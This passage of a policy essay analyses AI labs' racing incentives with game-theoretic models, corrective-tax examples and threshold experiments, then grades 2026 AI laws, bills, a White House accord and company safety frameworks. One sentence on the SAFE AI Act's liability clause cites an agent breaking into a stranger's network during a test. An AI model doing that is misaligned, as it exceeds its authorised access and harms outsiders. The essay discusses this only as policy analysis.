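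Publication weakens the incentive to do capability research whether or not that research is dangerous. Slower progress is the aim when capabilities reach dangerous levels. At harmless levels, however, a lab already earns too little from the knowledge that others copy, so compulsory publication could slow useful progress unless the state paid for it.

### A shared loss that cancels out

A model first posted in December 2025 gives a bleaker result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe would not deter rivals from racing to AGI at all. Suppose that deploying it costs $100 billion and has an 80 percent chance of going safely, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize of $300 billion. If it goes wrong, each side loses $1,000 billion. The expected results, in billions of dollars, are:

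- **First to deploy:** 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = −60
- **Second:** −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Each side would rather go first, even though it expects to lose $60 billion. The expected $200 billion loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not it goes first, so it doesn't affect the choice. Going first is better whenever the prize is above $125 billion, but it is profitable in expectation only if the prize is above $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as large, the upper figure would rise to $2,625 billion and the lower one would not change.

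Nuclear deterrence differs from a race between AI labs because a country that refrains from a first strike may avoid war. If waiting would prevent the war, only striking brings the loss, so a larger loss makes a first strike less attractive.

Fear of the catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a lab thinks its own chance of deploying safely is 80 percent and its rival's is 70 percent. Going first would cut its expected losses from catastrophe by $100 billion, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy however small the prize. Tan notes that the leaders of several labs have justified racing by saying they care more about safety than their rivals do.

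The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys with the same risk. If both held back in the first example, each would get zero, and neither would gain by deploying alone, because it would expect to lose $60 billion. The same payoffs can therefore lead to either racing or restraint, depending on what each side expects of the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's models the disaster is also shared, but it doesn't cancel out, because one firm's restraint can make it less likely. Tan's result best describes labs already convinced that their rivals will deploy anyway.

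Tan also thinks verification would work better early in a race than at the end. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away, a lab has time to be careful. If they report that the rival is about to win, the lagging lab may rush out an unsafe system.

### Signs to look for in the industry

Public statements suggest that the leading labs would slow down if their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh report that by late September, Amodei had publicly called for pacing, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had voiced support.

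Such statements are weak evidence, because a lab that intends to race also gains if its rivals slow down. A regulator with access to labs' records could look for stronger signs:

| Question | Evidence to collect | Sign that restraint is possible |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous do labs think the next step is? | Internal risk estimates and the decisions based on them | Managers delay projects because of the estimates |
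| How would they respond to a rival's slowdown? | Computing power used for research after a rival delays a model | Research slows at the other labs too |
| How long can they hide progress? | Dates when models finish training and when rivals learn of them | Rivals learn within weeks |
| How much does being first matter? | Customers and profits kept after rivals catch up | The leader's advantage fades quickly |

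A serious accident that labs survive would also help distinguish the models. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little, because the winner would still take nearly everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, an accident that convinced labs the hazard was higher could move them from racing to pacing. If labs continued their research at full speed after a serious accident, that would favor Tan's view, or suggest that they still thought the hazard was too low to justify slowing down.

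Regulators should look closely at the labs that are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development depended on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race, and found that it was falling behind that led them to choose unsafe development. Each participant's risky choices endangered only that participant, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm a reckless lab's rivals, so real labs may have even less reason to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a lagging firm can safely race until it catches up, because only the leader creates danger. That would not be safe if a less capable but more careless lab could also cause a catastrophe.

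## Designing rules that rule out the worse equilibrium

In the race models, at some levels of danger, labs could either all pace or all race, depending on what each expects the others to do. A regulator would like a rule under which racing is no longer an equilibrium. An ordinary corrective tax may not do this, even if the regulator measures every harm correctly.

### A tax for two labs

Two invented labs each choose whether to pace or race. The table shows what they earn, in billions of dollars, with lab A's figure first:

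| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| Lab A races | 7, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B paces, A earns 10 by pacing and 7 by racing, so it paces. If B races, A earns 4 by pacing and 6 by racing, so it races. The same is true for B, so there are two equilibria, one in which both labs pace and one in which both race. Both labs prefer the first, but each will pace only if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that the other will too.

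Suppose both labs are racing and a regulator taxes each for the harm it does to the other. If A stopped racing, B would earn 7 instead of 6, so the harm is 1. With a tax of 1, a lab that races against a racing rival keeps 5, which is still better than the 4 it would get by pacing. The tax helps because a lab now needs only a 20 percent chance that its rival will pace to make pacing worthwhile. But two labs that fully expect each other to race will keep racing.

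When its rival races, a lab gains 2 more from racing than from pacing, so the tax has to exceed 2. At a rate of 3, the lab is left with 3 if it races and 4 if it paces. Each lab then paces whatever it expects the other to do, and neither pays tax. This works only if the regulator keeps the rate at 3 while the labs are still racing. If it remeasures the harm, finds that it is 1 and cuts the tax to match, racing becomes an equilibrium again.

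The textbook rate, which equals the marginal harm in the best outcome, would have worked here. If both labs are pacing and one starts racing, its rival's earnings fall from 10 to 4, so the textbook rate is 6. The regulator goes wrong by recalculating the rate while both labs are racing, when each lab's racing does little further harm to the other.

Harm to the public might also raise the tax enough to end the race. This happens if the second lab to race adds more than 1 to expected public harm, because even the recalculated tax then exceeds 2. But if one racing lab is enough to create the whole danger, the second adds nothing and the tax stays at 1, which is the leveling-off problem from the one-lab case.

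The regulator doesn't need a precise estimate, since every tax rate above 2 has the same effect and labs that pace pay nothing. But it has to be able to tell pacing from racing and be right that pacing is better. If the danger turned out not to exist, a high tax would slow both labs without any benefit.

### Counting how others will respond

Industrial policy faces a similar problem, because a new industry may be worth joining only if others join too. In *How to Fix a Coordination Failure*, Sturm (2023) proposes a "super-Pigouvian" policy that pays people both for the direct effect of their choices and for the effect on others' later choices.

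Sturm's example has two workers who choose in turn between a traditional job and industry. Suppose, for illustration, that a traditional worker always produces 1.5, a lone industrial worker produces 1, and two industrial workers produce 2 each. Total output is then 4 if both choose industry and 3 if neither does. But a worker who enters an empty industry raises no one else's output, so the ordinary corrective subsidy is zero and both workers may stay in traditional jobs.

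Sturm's policy sets their pay by working backward:

1. If the first worker has chosen industry, the second raises total output from 2.5 to 4 by following. Industry should therefore pay the second worker 1.5 more than the traditional job, or 3 instead of 1.5.
2. The first worker's choice of industry leads the second to follow, which raises total output from 3 to 4. Industry should therefore pay the first worker 1 more than the traditional job, or 2.5 instead of 1.5.

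Both workers now choose industry. Together they receive 5.5 but produce only 4, so the government recovers the difference through a fixed tax that doesn't depend on their choices. If the government had assumed that the second worker would stay in a traditional job regardless, it would have offered the first only 1 for industry, and neither would have moved.

The same accounting changes the value of one lab's restraint. If both labs are racing and only one switches to pacing, their combined earnings fall from 12 to 11, so restraint looks wasteful. If the other lab then switches too, the total rises to 20, and counting that response turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 8. A lab that expects its rival to race regardless gives up 2 by pacing. Sturm's method would add this 2 to the gain of 8 and charge the lab 10 for racing, far more than the regulator needs to change the lab's mind.

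### What the policy requires

Sturm proves that every equilibrium under this policy is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. The last person to choose receives the full social value of the choice and so chooses well. The person before can count on that, and so on back to the first. This works only if the government sets charges even for situations nobody expects to arise, because someone who abandons a bad equilibrium needs those who choose later to have a reason to follow.

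The proof assumes that only one person chooses at a time and that everyone who chooses later sees that choice. Two people choosing at once could still make the worse choice because each expects the other to. Labs plan training runs in private and at overlapping times, so these assumptions are a serious limitation.

It also suggests a remedy that may not need a tax. If lab A publicly and irreversibly committed to pacing, B would earn 10 by pacing and 7 by racing, so B would pace too. A can foresee this, so it has a good reason to commit first. Sturm's workers need payment because each ignores their own influence on everyone else, but a frontier lab knows that its rivals are watching. A regulator could therefore help by making labs' decisions visible and hard to reverse.

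The government Sturm describes needs to know what each person's choice is worth to everyone else, including the effects on later choices, but it doesn't need to know the best outcome in advance. Sturm suggests that researchers could estimate those later effects and households could report how much they value the results, much as governments combine climate science with estimates of the cost of damage when they price carbon.

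That would be harder with labs. Sturm assumes that the government can get honest answers, partly because one person's answer hardly affects policy in a large economy. With three labs, each answer could noticeably change the others' charges, so each lab would have a reason to exaggerate the harm its rivals do. People also have to predict correctly the results of choices nobody has made before. For the flat tax in the two-lab example, the regulator needs only a rough upper estimate of what a lab gains by racing against a racing rival, and can set the rate well above it.

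### A modest gain in the Korean example

Sturm estimated the value of the super-Pigouvian policy with a model of South Korea's 1973–1979 drive to build up its heavy and chemical industries. Firms in the model decide whether to pay for a more productive technology, which is worth more when other firms use it too. With ordinary corrective subsidies, the industries could either modernize or remain stuck with the old technology, whereas the super-Pigouvian policy ensures that they modernize.

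The gain over the worst outcome under ordinary subsidies is equivalent to raising the value these industries add by about 2 percent. It is small because the new technology costs almost as much as it is worth. Sturm chose the size and persistence of productivity shocks to illustrate how two equilibria can arise, so the exercise doesn't show that Korea was in danger of getting stuck in the worse one.

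The 2 percent figure is a poor guide to AI, because the value of avoiding a bad equilibrium depends on how much worse it is than the good one. In the two-lab example, moving from racing to pacing raises the labs' earnings by two thirds, not counting any benefit to the public.

### Correcting the charge at every step

Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, defends the rule that failed in the two-lab example. Under this rule, the regulator charges everyone for the harm they currently cause and updates the charge as behavior changes. The regulator doesn't need to know people's private costs or which outcome is best.

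In the two-lab example, the charge for racing is 1 when the other lab races and 6 when the other lab paces. With these charges, a lab's gain or loss from switching equals the change in the labs' combined earnings. Those earnings are 20 if both pace, 11 if only one does, and 12 if both race. Both pacing and both racing are local peaks, because the total falls if one lab switches from either.

Sandholm escapes the worse equilibrium by assuming that people occasionally make mistakes, and that mistakes with larger losses are rarer. A lab that stops racing by mistake loses 1, while a lab that starts racing by mistake when both are pacing loses 9. Mistakes therefore move labs from racing to pacing far more often than the other way. If mistakes are rare enough, the labs spend almost all their time pacing in the long run.

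The labs may take too long to reach the pacing equilibrium. Suppose a racing lab mistakenly chooses to pace once in about 150 decisions. By Sandholm's formula for how people choose, the two labs would need about 300 decisions on average to reach that equilibrium. If they made one decision a month between them, that would take 25 years, and a catastrophe could come first. Sturm's policy doesn't rely on mistakes and is efficient from the start, but it requires much more information.

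Updating the charge works better when there is only one peak. Sandholm began with traffic, where each extra driver slows the others. *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* shows that if the total effect of congestion has the right shape, charges based on current traffic lead drivers to the best outcome from any starting point. A race is different because one lab's racing makes racing more attractive to the other.

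### Whether a government would keep the charge

A charge meant to prevent racing has to be credible in advance. In the Korean example, Sturm's subsidy is close to the ordinary one except near a tipping point, where about 12 percent of firms use the new technology. There it rises to roughly five times the technology's fixed costs. Sturm doubts that a government could credibly promise so much, but notes that covering the extra fixed costs would be enough. A government unsure where the tipping point is could also spread smaller subsidies over a wider range, though this would fund some investments that aren't worth making.

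The government may want to relax a tax on racing, even though the tax doesn't require it to spend money. Suppose both labs keep racing despite a tax of 3. Each can truthfully say that its racing harms the other by only 1, and can add that the tax helps foreign competitors. A government reconsidering the tax at that point might well cut it to 1. If the labs expect this, they have reason to keep racing until it happens.

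How much doubt the tax can survive depends on its size. Let *T* be the tax written into law and *q* the chance, in the labs' view, that the government will keep it instead of cutting it to 1. The expected tax has to exceed 2, so

*q* > 1 / (*T* − 1)

A tax of 3 works only if the labs see more than a 50 percent chance that it will last. That threshold falls to 20 percent at the textbook rate of 6 and to 10 percent at a rate of 11. A higher rate can therefore work even when the labs are more doubtful that it will last, unless it is so high that nobody believes the government would collect it.

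The government could make the tax more credible by collecting it in advance as a deposit, refundable only to labs that paced. Officials who wanted to spare a racing lab would then have to refund its deposit, which is politically harder than failing to collect a tax.

The law could also limit the reasons for changing the tax rate. New evidence that the danger is smaller than expected would justify lowering it, but labs racing despite the tax would not, because lowering the rate whenever labs ignore it would encourage them to ignore it. These reasons may be hard to separate in practice, since a lab that wants a lower tax will present evidence that its models are safe.

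### When the threshold is uncertain

No government can tax a lab in a rival country, so nations that want to prevent a race need another penalty, and the danger itself might be enough. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when avoiding a threshold is worth enough to each country.

Experiments suggest that cooperation depends on how well people know where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, while uncertainty about the threshold's location caused cooperation to collapse. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes to cause that collapse, in an experiment with 500 students in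 Germany.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 apiece and ten more that cost €1 apiece. Every chip that anyone contributed earned all ten players €0.05 each. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players announced nonbinding pledges and then made their actual contributions once. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version:

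| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second version, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The results then worsened abruptly, much as the theory predicts. Suppose that a group is about to contribute enough to be completely safe, and one player considers holding back an expensive chip. The player saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a gain of €0.95. The missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. Holding back therefore pays if

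width > 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips

Full cooperation is an equilibrium when the range is 145 to 155. It is not an equilibrium when the range is 140 to 160 or wider, although it is still best for the group. Even with the widest range, each player would have finished with €30 if everyone had contributed everything, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed anything.

In the widest version, withholding an expensive chip adds only €0.15 to a player's expected loss, so the player gains a net €0.80. A fine of slightly more than €0.80 for each expensive chip withheld would have made full contribution worthwhile.

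The formula also gives some reason for hope about AI. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to 158 chips, and cooperation could survive in every version. An AI catastrophe would cost each country enormously, so governments that took it seriously might hold back despite great uncertainty about the threshold. But the students all knew that doing nothing would bring the loss, while governments don't agree that doing nothing about AI would bring catastrophe. The students' chips also added up, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, but if a single lab can cross the threshold, nobody else's restraint can make up for its racing.

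### Whether better warnings would help

Better tests might narrow the uncertainty as labs approach the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tried this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group missed its threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

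When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups reached that amount. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30 percent did. Some groups started with the wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through. Only 40 percent reached $120 after a warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, while 70 percent did after one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132. With ten groups in each version, even the increase from 30 to 70 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

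Warnings can also come too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger experiment, with 750 people, in which some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was probably about 150 tokens instead of 100. A group that was halfway to 100 could then reach 150 only by contributing the maximum in every remaining round. After a moderately precise warning, 28 percent of groups reached 150, and after a very precise one, 36 percent did. Even among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was 150, only 64 percent reached it, whereas every group reached a known threshold of 100, so people may fail to cooperate simply because they have to contribute too much.

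Pledges made at the start of this experiment were a poor guide to what groups eventually contributed, but those made halfway through were usually better. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest that countries renew their commitments when a warning arrives. An AI agreement could similarly require new commitments after each major test result. But evaluators cannot yet locate any AI threshold nearly as precisely as the warnings that worked best did, so countries need a way to enforce restraint while the thresholds are still uncertain.

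### Rules that depend on what the other country does

Suppose the two labs are in different countries. With the original payoffs, one country may be able to end the race alone. If country A imposes a lasting tax above 2 on its own lab, that lab will pace whatever the other lab does. Country B's lab then earns 10 by pacing and 7 by racing, so it paces too.

An unconditional pacing rule fails if racing alone is worth more than pacing together. If a lone racer earned 11 instead of 7, for example, Country B's lab would race, leaving A's with 4. Country A can protect itself with a rule that its lab paces only as long as B's does. If B's lab then races, it earns 11 only until A finds out and responds, and 6 after that.

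Whether this deters B depends on how fast A can respond. Treat the payoffs as yearly amounts over a two-year contest, and let *d* be the share of that time during which B's lab races alone. Cheating pays if

11*d* + 6(1 − *d*) > 10

or if *d* is more than 80 percent, which is about 19 months. If racing alone earned 20 a year, cheating would pay after only about 7 months. A lead that stayed valuable after A responded would shorten both times. Verification therefore has to be faster when the prize for winning is larger. But some improvements in detection can backfire when rivals deeply distrust each other, as Fudenberg and Koh found.

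False alarms are a further problem for a fast response. Suppose that each country inspects the other every three months, and each inspection has a 5 percent chance of wrongly detecting a race. Over three years there are 24 inspections, so the chance of avoiding any false alarm is only 29 percent. If a single alarm ended the agreement for good, the agreement would probably collapse within those three years even if both sides complied. It would be more likely to survive if the response ended automatically unless a second inspection confirmed the violation, though this would give a real cheater a little more time.

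Conditional promises also need a common starting date. If each country promises to hold back as soon as the other does, both can keep their promises and still race forever. An agreement could instead take effect in both countries on the same day, once both have passed the necessary laws and admitted inspectors, so that neither risks being the only one to hold back at the start.

It is dangerous for a country to resume racing in order to punish another for doing so. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions as a penalty. Limits on chip sales or market access could likewise punish a country without making anyone's AI more dangerous. To rule out the equilibrium in which both countries race, though, the penalty must still apply when both break the rules. Neither is then well placed to punish the other, so the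 penalty would have to come from third countries that supply the chips or buy the AI services.

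## Judging the laws, bills and pledges of 2026

None of the main rules that governments and labs had adopted or proposed by December 2026 relies on a corrective tax. They rely on publication, testing, permission and promises. The theory so far suggests five tests for them. A good rule should:

1. act before the threshold, since the damage may be permanent and a marginal measurement taken afterward may look harmless
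2. bind every lab, since one lab's restraint achieves little while its rivals race
3. limit the dangerous quantity itself, whether that is capability, speed or hazard
4. leave the benefits of early, harmless progress alone
5. stay in force if labs race anyway, since labs that expect a rule to give way have a reason to keep racing

| Measure and status | Acts before the threshold | Binds every lab | Limits the danger itself | Leaves early benefits alone | Holds if labs race |
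|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Before sale, but barely inside the lab | Labs that sell in the EU | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Warns only | Lighter duties for labs with little revenue | No | Yes | Labs can loosen their own frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Warns only | Lighter duties for labs with little revenue | No | Yes | Labs can loosen their own frameworks |
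| White House Accord (voluntary) | Warns only | Six companies | No | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | By emergency order | Lighter duties for labs with little revenue | By emergency order | Yes | Partly |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Before release | Labs under US law | By refusing approval | If approval is quick | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, but mostly after 18 months | Labs under US law | Yes, if the regulator uses its powers | Depends on the limits chosen | Yes |
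| Company frameworks (voluntary) | Yes | One company each | Partly | Yes | No |

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU law has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. The European Commission can designate other models too. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

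These duties began in August 2025, although models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The invented lab gains $12.5 billion a year by moving from level 5 to level 10, so a 3 percent fine would deter it only if its revenue exceeded about $417 billion. Losing the European market would usually cost a developer far more than the fine.

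The law's main weakness is that it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market and largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own work. A voluntary code of practice extends risk assessment to the development stage, but a lab could still use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and the Commission would have little say.

The Commission can move the compute threshold in either direction as training methods improve. That is a real advantage over a fixed limit.

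### State laws that rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

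New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier law and describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

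AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument has some merit. The reports on internal use could reveal to a regulator a danger that the EU law would miss, and publishing a few documents places almost no burden on the developer of a harmless model.

The labs choose their own risk thresholds, and no state official can stop a model merely because it is dangerous. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can avoid this by weakening the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a race began, every lab could legally loosen its framework in the same month.

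### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a two-page accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

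The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and thought AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord has since become somewhat firmer, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls it a "nonbinding accord". On December 3 the heads of the government's AI task force and company executives set deadlines for four goals of the accord. The companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that they have until the end of January 2027 to write standards for their controls and set up the independent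 committees. It also reports that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the same January timing for the control standards and board reviews.

The accord at least covers training, so its controls could catch a danger before release. But it sets no maximum level of risk and no limit on speed, so an auditor can confirm that a lab's monitoring works while the lab develops as fast as it can. In a letter to senators two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups welcomed the labs' voluntary transparency but argued that it extends only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

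### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has three serious proposals before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Its July version starts from the same 10²⁶ operations as California's law and adds duties as a company grows. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers, which count the previous three years together:

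- **All frontier developers** must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain a licensed outside verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time.

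The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day. A company has to meet both the revenue and spending conditions, which leaves a gap. A lab that spent $20 billion of investors' money on research and sold nothing would face only the lightest duties, even though it might be the most eager to win.

The emergency power does cover such a lab. If a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce can suspend its development, release or internal use. A lab that ignores an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations are crimes. At that rate, a single violation would cost $3.65 billion a year, less than a third of what the invented lab gains by crossing the threshold, so deterrence would depend largely on the threat of prosecution.

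An order would be hard to keep in force. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one lasts 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding. A 12-month pause would take one provisional order and four final ones. Each order would apply to a single developer, so its rivals could continue their work.

It is also unclear how likely a catastrophe has to be. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. A court could read this to cover any model that today has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster, or only a model that is about to cause one. With the costs used earlier to illustrate false alarms, a regulator should hold back any model with more than about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. The second reading would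 therefore make the power nearly useless.

The harm must also arise from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This requirement excludes a gradual loss of control and a wave of separate small attacks.

### Two flaws in the July text

Under the bill, a verifier has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test compares total benefits and risks at only one level of capability. When the invented lab's damage levels off, the lab and other firms together gain $70 billion a year at level 10 and the expected damage is $40 billion, so the lab passes. It passes even at level 7, the bottom of the valley. Society would be $17.5 billion a year better off at level 5 than at level 10, but the bill gives the verifier no reason to compare the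 two. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to show that a safer model, including its previous one, would not do more good overall.

One strength of the test in a race is that it concerns the model's own benefits and risks, so a lab can't pass merely by showing that its rivals already create the same danger.

The bill's other flaw is that it lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet it also requires the regulator to set a threshold that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better methods into account. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, then in two years a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today will need only 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the law will not cover it. The EU's approach is better because the EU can lower its threshold.

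LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the July bill to committee on July 23 and records no action since. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision drops a clause that would have stopped states from imposing their own rules of this kind. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revision.

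### Licensing and limits on speed

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with outside verifiers doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues see this as writing the Trump administration's current approach into law. Such a license works well even when labs are racing, because each lab needs one whatever the others do, and a refusal stops an open-weight release that nobody could later reverse. But it comes too late if the danger begins while the lab is still using the model privately.

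The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

It is also the only proposal that directly limits speed. The regulator could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to model development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The limits on inputs could include the shares of computing power that the AI Futures Project proposed, and would apply to every lab at once.

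The power to slow labs helps only if it is used well. Slowing them without securing more safety research could add to the danger, and slowing them too early would give up harmless progress for no benefit.

Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, those 18 months would bring about three years of progress at the old pace. The whole dangerous period in Gan's main scenario also lasts 18 months, so the limits on speed could take effect just as the race ended. Congress could shorten the wait by writing a provisional limit into the law and letting the regulator revise it.

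The draft's liability clause would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. This suits cases such as an agent breaking into a stranger's network during a test, but it is much less suited to cases where a criminal uses a model that works exactly as intended. Victims also can't recover more money than the developer has.

All three proposals face an earlier deadline. They will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

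### What the companies promise themselves

The leading labs had safety frameworks before any law required them. The frameworks name dangerous capabilities, tests for those capabilities, and safeguards to have in place once a model reaches them. These capability triggers suit the problem better than training compute does, because they depend on what a model can do and can apply before release.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is the clearest example. It applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. The first of the five tests requires this kind of action on a forecast.

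The consequences of the finding are less impressive. Anthropic once promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. The threshold now works mainly as a warning to the public and to Anthropic's own managers, and does not limit how fast the company can develop its models.

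Other labs' frameworks also make safeguards partly dependent on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's framework, whether the company adopts the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

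OpenAI's condition repeats the mistake of the regulator who recalculates a tax while both labs are racing, because each lab can truthfully claim that its own relaxation hardly matters. California's law does not prevent this, since a lab that invokes such a clause is still following its framework.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Critics of frontier rules often suspect that large labs want them because the rules would be harder on smaller competitors. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer, through the Office of Rep. Obernolte, that it covers only developers that invest heavily in AI and so spares "smaller innovators" the red tape.

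That answers most of the objection as it applies to start-ups, but less of it for a company just over a threshold. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years would spend about 6 percent of its budget on compliance, while a lab that spends $30 billion a year would spend less than 0.1 percent. Basing duties on spending alone, and increasing them gradually as spending rises, would help the smaller developer and would also cover a rich lab that sells nothing.

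Limits on how fast labs may improve their models can protect incumbents more directly. If every lab may improve by at most 20 percent a year, a lab that starts at 60 percent of the leader's capability can never catch up. A cap on capability would restrain the leader first and let followers close the gap. A regulator worried about competition therefore has a reason to limit capability as well as its rate of improvement, though it would then have more labs near the cap to monitor.

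Incumbents may also protect themselves by getting weak rules passed. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Congress might also lose interest in the subject after passing a weak law. A lab's support for regulation is therefore poor evidence for or against a bill, and we have to check what the text would make the lab give up.

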